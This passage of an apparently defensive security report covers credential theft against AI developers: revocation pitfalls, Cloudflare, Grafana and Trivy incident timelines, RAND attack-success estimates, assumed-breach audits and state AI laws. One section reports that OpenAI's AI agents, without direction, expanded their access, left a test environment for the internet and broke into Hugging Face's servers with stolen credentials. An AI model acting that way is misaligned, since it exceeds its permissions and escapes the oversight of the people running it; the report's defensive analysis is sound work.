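7. Watch for a return. Anything that still presents a revoked key is either a forgotten program or the intruder, so each attempt should raise an alert.

If weights are leaving the network, the developer should block the transfer before doing anything else. Copying a one-terabyte model may take only 13 minutes, so the analyst on duty needs permission to cut the connection without first contacting a manager.

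### Malware that punishes revocation

In the TanStack attack of May 2026, it was especially important to remove the malware before revoking the stolen token. The malware left a program running in the background that used the token. According to Akamai, an internet security company, if the victim revoked the token, the program immediately wiped the victim's home directory, which holds a user's own files. SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online threats, calls this a dead-man's switch.

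Early advice didn't always account for the switch. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* relayed the security company Socket's advice to rotate all secrets immediately, starting with the tokens used to publish packages. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, from the software company Infinum, describes a more cautious plan. Infinum scanned all its machines centrally for traces of the malware. It would have isolated any infected machine, copied its disk and confirmed that the switch was inactive before replacing any secrets. The scan apparently found no infected machines, so Infinum did not have to carry out the rest of the plan.

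Isolating the laptop first is better when it takes minutes. But if Ruth's is in a hotel room and nobody can reach it, the thief can use her keys for as long as the developer waits. If a key gives access to weights or research code, the developer should revoke it at once and accept that it may have to restore her files from a backup.

### Cloudflare, 2023

In October 2023, an intruder used a token taken from Okta, Cloudflare's single sign-on provider, to get into Cloudflare's systems. Cloudflare says it noticed this more than 24 hours before Okta told it. The breach exposed thousands of credentials, and Cloudflare meant to rotate them all. According to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, it missed one token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed that nobody used them. In a response quoted in CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’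 Impact From Okta Breach*, Okta said it had told customers about the breach on October 19 and shared guidance on rotating credentials.

The intruder began trying the credentials on November 14, 27 days after the October break-in. Cloudflare's single sign-on rejected them. The next day, the intruder used the missed token and one of the service accounts to get into the company's Atlassian wiki and bug database. The intruder read 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of more than two million tickets. Some of the tickets were about rotating secrets and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. Responders should therefore plan their work where suspect accounts can't read it.

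On November 16, the intruder created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, in case Cloudflare closed the first one. On November 22, the intruder installed remote-control software on the Atlassian server, and over the next day looked at 120 code repositories and packaged 76 of them for copying. Cloudflare couldn't confirm that the 76 left its network but treated them as stolen. Most dealt with backups, remote access, identity and how Cloudflare runs its global network.

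The intruder set off an automatic alert on November 23 by adding the service account to an administrator group. Prince and colleagues give the times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| November 23, 15:58 | Intruder adds the service account to the group |
| 16:00 | Alert reaches the security team |
| 16:35 | Team closes the service account |
| 17:23 | Team finds and closes the spare account |
| November 24, 10:44 | Last known activity by the intruder |
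| 11:59 | Team removes the remote-control software |

Closing the account that triggered the alert left the intruder with two other ways in, and the intruder's last known activity came 18 hours later. In the 35 minutes before the first closure, the intruder could also have copied the one-terabyte model more than twice at 10 gigabits per second. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, the intruder could have copied only about a quarter of a gigabyte in that time.

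Cloudflare credits its access controls, firewall rules and security keys with keeping the intruder out of its global network and customer data. Cloudflare sells such products, but CrowdStrike, an outside security company, investigated separately and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. Cloudflare believes the attacker worked for a state.

The clean-up was far larger than the one that failed in October. Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems, physically separated its test systems, and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. The intruder had tried and failed to reach a new data centre in São Paulo, so Cloudflare returned the equipment there to its manufacturers. The manufacturers found nothing wrong, but Cloudflare replaced the equipment anyway. Much of the technical staff worked on the clean-up until January 5.

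### Grafana, 2026

Grafana Labs made a very similar mistake in May 2026, when the TanStack malware ran on machines that automatically build and test the company's software. Grafana detected the malware the same day and quickly rotated many tokens, but explained a week later that it had wrongly judged one automated workflow to be unaffected. The intruder used a credential from that workflow. The times below, also in UTC, come from Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

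| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11, 19:21 | Malware copies credentials |
| May 14, 07:21 | Intruder first uses the missed credential to change code |
| May 14, 13:28 | Intruder starts copying repositories |
| May 15, 20:57 | Extortion group publishes its demand |
| May 16, 08:30 | Security team learns of the demand |
| May 16, 17:39 | Team confirms the intrusion |
| May 16, 21:10 | Team finishes suspending every app connected to GitHub |
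| May 17, 23:23 | Team finishes replacing or suspending all credentials the intruder might have had |

The intruder copied all of Grafana's repositories, including private ones that held internal tools, business contacts and some email addresses from old marketing campaigns. Suspending the apps and credentials shut the intruder out, but only after the copying was done. The copying had begun 43 hours before the security team heard of the ransom demand, which Grafana refused to pay.

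Grafana's own timeline includes malicious changes that it found and reversed, although the company says its code "was not altered". Outside investigators at Mandiant reported more narrowly that they found no evidence of tampering in the company's public code or in the production repositories that supply its users. Grafana also found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems. Those customers include Anthropic, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so AI developers also need a list of the keys they have given to vendors.

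After the intrusion, Grafana stopped all but critical changes to its code for just over eight days. Before a repository could return to normal, staff had to review it fully and move it to a token broker, a service that issues short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. The company also checked 280 apps, reduced their permissions and removed several.

A year earlier, after the intrusion that its decoy keys revealed, Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025) had announced that short-lived tokens were already in place. The change evidently hadn't reached every system, because the credential missed in May 2026 still worked 60 hours after the theft. According to the 2025 review, stopping all deployments also delayed the blog post announcing the incident, because Grafana manages its website as code. A company needs a way to reach its customers that doesn't depend on the systems it may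 have to shut down.

### The chance of missing one

Suppose a theft exposes 200 credentials, and a developer has a 99% chance of replacing each one. On average, the developer will miss two. If the chances are independent, the probability of replacing all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

| Exposed credentials | Chance of replacing each | Average number missed | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|---|
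| 200 | 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 2,000 | 99.9% | 2 | 14% |

If Cloudflare's "thousands" of exposed credentials means at least 2,000, it replaced at least 99.8% of them, and the intruder still got in. Extra care alone is therefore unlikely to be enough for a large company. Cutting the number of credentials by 90% helps as much as cutting the rate of mistakes in replacing them by 90%.

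In practice, mistakes in replacing credentials aren't independent. Grafana misjudged a whole workflow, and an error like that can leave several credentials in place. For the same average number of missed credentials, clustered mistakes make it more likely that none are missed, but they raise the number missed when any are. A missed credential may also give access to nothing important. One of the four that Cloudflare missed led only to a cloud environment with no sensitive data.

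#### Better inventories

An inventory lists each credential, its owner, what it opens and which programs use it. It shouldn't be used to exempt credentials that seem unused from replacement, which was Cloudflare's error. Believing that nobody uses a credential is a reason to revoke it immediately, because revoking an unused credential breaks nothing. If the belief is wrong, some program will stop and its owner will complain, which is an easy way to find out.

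The developer should then check the result against a different source. Without consulting the first list, it can get a list from each service of every credential that was issued before the theft and still works. If this second check catches 90% of what the first one missed, the chance of replacing all 200 rises from 13% to 82%. Some services can't produce such a list, as with the storage link in the Microsoft case, and the developer may then have to replace the service's main key.

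#### Automatic expiry

A credential that expires automatically stops working even if no one remembers to revoke it. A 24-hour credential would have been useless to Grafana's intruder, who waited 60 hours, and a one-week credential would have been useless to Cloudflare's, if neither intruder could renew it.

Expiry can cause outages, because programs stop if they can't renew their credentials. If keys last 24 hours and programs renew them after 12, staff have at least 12 hours to repair a broken renewal service. With one-hour keys renewed halfway through, they could have as little as 30 minutes. A developer could use the shorter lifetime for weight storage and the longer one for ordinary research jobs.

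#### Replacing everything at once

Replacing credentials a few at a time avoids a large outage, but an intruder may be able to use the old ones that still work to steal the new ones. In late February 2026, attackers took a privileged token from the automated build system of Trivy, an open-source security scanner maintained by Aqua Security. The Trivy team rotated its credentials on March 1, but not all at once. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, the rotation lasted a few days, during which the attacker could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets.

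On March 19, the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy. The team contained that attack within about three hours, but the attacker returned on March 22, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) recommends revoking every credential at the same time, before issuing any replacements.

Shutting systems down to replace credentials means stopping an AI developer's training jobs and possibly its public service. If 20,000 GPUs stand idle for six hours at an assumed $2 an hour each, the loss is $240,000, not counting lost sales. That loss is reasonable when an intruder may be able to read new secrets as the developer creates them, but too high for one leaked key with narrow permissions.

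In cases between these extremes, the developer can first revoke the credentials that can read or issue others, such as those of the build system and the secrets store. Once the intruder can't obtain new secrets, the developer can revoke the rest in groups, so that fewer programs are down at a time. Practising this on one part of the network each quarter would show which programs break and how long they take to restart.

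### Six hours or less

Cloudflare's intruder waited nearly four weeks and Grafana's waited 60 hours, but future victims may get less time. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on September 8, describes a criminal campaign that stole thousands of credentials from third parties in under six hours. The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems. From there, they used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run the campaign, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

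AI agents fixed technical problems and switched internet addresses without an operator. The traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate. The attacker took thousands of credentials in six hours, including the time spent planning. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, that is an average of one every 11 seconds.

The campaign collected credentials from many organisations, so it doesn't show how fast an intruder could search one AI developer's network. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. That may already be out of date. On October 30, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offered guidance against "machine-speed intrusions", and the group's November report is titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

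Grafana took almost 30 hours from confirming the intrusion to dealing with the last credential, but only three and a half hours to suspend every connected app. Suspending access is much faster than replacing credentials, so a developer should be able to suspend a whole class of credentials with one command and replace them afterwards.

Software could give that command without waiting for an analyst, but false alarms would interrupt people's work. If each wrongful suspension interrupts an hour of work, a detector with 100 false alerts a day would waste 100 working hours daily. Requiring two of the three signals in the earlier example would cut the loss to about 109 hours a year. Automatic suspension is therefore reasonable for combined signals and for decoy keys, but an analyst should review weaker alerts before an account is suspended.

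## Judging whether a developer's defences are good enough

A board member, auditor or regulator needs a rough idea of how often credential attacks succeed, and a few figures that show how well a particular AI developer would resist them. RAND's 2024 report gives estimates of success for each of its five attacker classes.

### RAND's estimates for credential attacks

RAND asked the experts it interviewed how feasible each of its 38 attack vectors was for each class. It showed them draft scores, collected corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Scores run from 1 to 5, and each stands for a range of probabilities that a single operation will succeed. These are the ranges for the four credential attacks:

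| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Using exposed credentials | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Credential attacks are among the easiest on RAND's list. Only three of the 38 vectors reach the 40–60% range for amateurs, and two of them are social engineering and using exposed credentials. For OC3, which covers crime syndicates and insiders, the only vectors above 80% are social engineering and expanding illegitimate access.

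RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other barriers remained, so these percentages are not the chance that someone steals a model. RAND also assumed the victim was an average technology company at SL1, which has MFA and single sign-on but not necessarily security keys. A developer that requires security keys everywhere should do much better against phishing than the table suggests, though perhaps no better against an impostor who calls the help desk.

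A theft usually takes several steps. If the steps are independent, an OC2 attacker would trick an employee and then expand that access about 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5, using the middle of each range), and an OC3 attacker about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Several attackers may also try. With three separate OC2 operations, the chance that at least one completes both steps is about 73%, though a successful intruder would still have to get past the controls on the weights.

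The scores represent what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, rather than a mathematical average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts largely agreed about credential attacks and weaker attackers, but agreed less about states. RAND warned that the scores might be too low, because many national security experts said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

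### What has dated since 2024

AI has made attack skills much easier to acquire. On July 23, 2026, the Hacktron researchers who later reached OpenAI's code asked a special version of Claude Opus 4.8 to write an attack on the company's help forum, but it failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening. By the next day Claude had found a way in, according to 凤凰网. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*, also credits the newer model.

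The intrusion at Hugging Face that month is stronger evidence, because AI agents carried it out without anyone directing them to. OpenAI reports that its models expanded their access and moved through a research test environment until they reached the internet. They then combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers. In 2024, RAND estimated that amateurs had at most a 20% chance of finding and using such a flaw.

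Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote afterwards that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that he also said models anyone can download were only months behind the leading ones in these skills. An attacker who runs such a model privately has no account for a provider to close.

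RAND's newer study had similar findings on the basic attacks. In May 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who judged exposed credentials and social engineering feasible even for amateurs, mainly because of human and process failures by the victim. Because the study concerned research insights, and the researchers later converted the experts' yes-or-no ratings to a five-point scale, the results can't show how much the odds have changed since 2024.

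Defences have improved too, for instance through sessions that work on only one device. But a developer needs months to install such a defence, whereas an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out. RAND's ranking of the attacks is probably still useful, but its percentages for OC1 and OC2 are probably too low, especially for expanding access.

### Five figures to ask for

The thresholds below are judgements based on the cases and calculations in earlier sections, not an official standard.

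| Figure | A good answer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can sign in only with phishing-resistant methods, and number of exceptions | Over 99.5%; no exceptions among people who can reach weights or reset accounts | Counts everyone who owns a key |
| People and service accounts able to read weights | A few dozen people at most, none permanently; a named owner for every service account | Omits people who can run code under a service account |
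| Test calls to the help desk | No resets in at least 60 calls, across all sites and shifts | Covers only the in-house day shift |
| Time to revoke all of one person's access | Minutes for anything that leads to weights, an hour for the rest | Stops the clock when someone closes the ticket |
| Furthest point reached by testers with an employee account | Well short of the weights, with an alert within a day | Starts from an account with unusually little access |

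The number of people who can read the weights is the easiest figure to understate. Suppose a developer lists 30 people and four service accounts with access. If 200 other researchers can run their own code under one of those accounts, 230 people can read the weights. An auditor should ask who can use each service account and who can add themselves to the list.

To measure how quickly its security team can revoke access, the developer can pick an employee, with her agreement, and treat her account as stolen. Testers save copies of her session tokens, access keys and app authorisations beforehand and keep trying them after the security team starts work. Suppose 40 of her 41 credentials stop working in five minutes and the last one keeps working for nine days. The average is about five hours, but an auditor needs the nine-day figure because an intruder needs only one working credential.

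An auditor should generate at least some of these figures independently, for example by taking the list of accounts directly from the identity service. A developer that needs several weeks to count the accounts that can read its weights probably isn't controlling that access closely.

### Assumed breach

In an assumed-breach test, the developer gives testers a working employee account and sees how far they can get. With Ruth's account and laptop, they could search her chat for keys, submit jobs to the cluster and give instructions to her coding agent. Their target would be a dummy file among the real checkpoints, so nobody has to handle real weights.

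Asking only whether testers can get in is less informative. At a company with thousands of employees, someone will eventually fall for a good lure, so it is no surprise when testers succeed, and when they fail they may just have run out of time. Neither result shows what would happen after an attacker got in.

A test of entry alone can rank a developer higher even though its model weights are more likely to be stolen. In a hypothetical example, an intruder has a 10% chance of hijacking an account at developer A in a given year, and an 80% chance of getting from there to the weights. At developer B, the chances are 60% and 2%. The yearly chance of theft is 8% at A and 1.2% at B, although A's accounts are harder to hijack.

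An assumed-breach test also covers dishonest employees, because the testers start with an insider's access. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story. Better sign-in security would not stop an employee from running such searches through his own account. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on what employees can access.

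The auditor should choose the starting accounts at random within several groups, such as researchers, contractors and administrators, so that the developer can't offer an unusually restricted one. The auditor should then report a timeline rather than a pass or fail. Suppose testers read all the research code on the first day, took over a service account on the sixth, and set off their first alert on the ninth, without reaching the dummy file that stood in for the model weights. The developer protected its weights but would have lost its research, and its monitoring was too slow.

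Four testers working for four weeks, or 16 person-weeks, would cost $160,000 at an assumed $10,000 a week each. That is about 0.2% of the reported cost of training GPT-4. RAND's OC2 attacker is one person working for several weeks, so the test is a fair imitation of that class. An OC4 operation has 100 people working for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks, and the test would involve only 0.3% of that effort. If even these testers reach the weights, the developer has a serious problem, but a state might still succeed where they fail.

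Such a test could be part of work that OpenAI announced on November 2, 2026, in which researchers from Cathedral, an outside security company, would join OpenAI's own teams in using its models to challenge its defences. A board member could ask which accounts Cathedral's researchers start with, and whether they may continue until they reach a dummy copy of the weights.

Outside testers are less useful when their access is limited. In September 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information from METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, in their independent audit after OpenAI's agents went rogue. His question doesn't prove that it had, but any audit report should list what the auditors asked for and didn't get.

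### Bug bounties as evidence

A board can learn from a bug bounty how many flaws outsiders have reported, but not how many exist. A year with few reports may mean the systems are secure, the rewards are too low, or the rules exclude the weak spots. OpenAI's programme, for instance, excluded the forum where Hacktron's route began. Bounty rules also commonly forbid deceiving employees, so bounties provide little evidence about whether an attacker could trick the help desk.

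A bounty works only if the company takes the reports seriously. According to the summary printed with The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story, OpenAI at first dismissed several flaws that independent researchers had found, but now says it acts promptly on reports. The time between a report and a fix is therefore a better figure to ask for than the total paid in bounties. OpenAI took 14 hours in the Hacktron case, while the xAI key still worked two months after the first warning.

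Overlap between reports can also give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another independently finds 15, and 10 appear in both reports. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, leaving about five. The true number remaining is likely to be higher, because both teams will tend to miss the flaws that are hardest to find.

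### What developers publish and what the law requires

Developers mostly publish descriptions of their controls, such as Anthropic's two-party approval and the expiring grants in OpenAI's 2024 design, and the laws require little more. These descriptions are useful, but they don't show how often the controls fail or how many people can get around them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". "Internal" covers insiders and presumably outsiders who use insiders' accounts. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, and developers may redact details to protect their cybersecurity.

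SB 53's reporting rule is also narrow. Theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign agency copied a model and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under that clause.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 called for protections against unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors", and made some thefts of model weights reportable even if nobody was hurt. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), compared with 15 days in California.

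Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could be more useful than another published framework if auditors test account security as well as read documents. An auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own framework won't find what the framework leaves out.

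The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about accounts. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories must set a security goal that covers "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The code lists measures that include MFA for anyone who can access unreleased weights, a review of that access at least every six months, and background checks. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same goals.

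The code also has signatories report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, within five days, even if no one is hurt. However, its security goal covers state attackers only if the developer expects them. The MFA rule doesn't require security keys, so a developer could apparently satisfy it with codes that a relay page can steal.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover the recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and called for lawmakers to expand those laws. Fortune adds that the EU's AI Act may require disclosure. Many account thefts would also fall outside the US laws. A regulator could partly fix this by requiring developers to report the five figures every year. Exact numbers might help an intruder choose a target, so developers could give them to the regulator in confidence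 and publish only ranges.

### Could current developers stop a capable state?

Aschenbrenner's memo after the 2023 breach was an early complaint that OpenAI was doing too little to defend itself against foreign governments. According to CryptoSlate, OpenAI disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the breach and told the board before he joined.

More former and current staff have since made similar criticisms. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees had warned for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries.

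Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was among the most targeted in the world and invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". AsiaOne reports that OpenAI also told Reuters it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository didn't contain model weights. One of Reuters' five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

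In his September 2026 statement about OpenAI's security audit, Brockman admitted serious problems, and the admission is credible because it is embarrassing. His claim that the company fixed them is harder to assess without knowing who did the audit, what it covered and whether anyone repeated the tests afterwards. An outside assumed-breach test after the repairs would be much better evidence.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also been hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. These recruits may know how state spies work, but hiring them doesn't show that the defences have improved.

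Sources in the Financial Times report of December 4 placed both companies at or just below RAND's level 3. That suggests their defences aren't good enough against the leading state-backed groups, which level 3 isn't meant to stop. Neither Widmann nor Brockman claimed that OpenAI could stop a determined state.

Critics and companies are partly talking about different things. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* treats the Hacktron case as a sign of how vulnerable frontier labs are, and that seems right for research secrets. If three people could reach OpenAI's main repository, a state probably could have too, at least before the repairs. The evidence that the weights are vulnerable is weaker, because none of these cases shows anyone reaching them. It still favours the critics, since the reported ratings and Anthropic's exclusion of targeted state attacks from its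 2025 measures both suggest that the defences were built for less capable attackers.

A government could help judge a developer's defences by lending some of its hackers for a long assumed-breach test, which would come closer to a state's resources than a four-person team can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that protecting research insights at the two highest levels might require government help anyway. The test would require the developer to let officials see its most valuable systems, and the government to risk revealing some of its methods to a private company.
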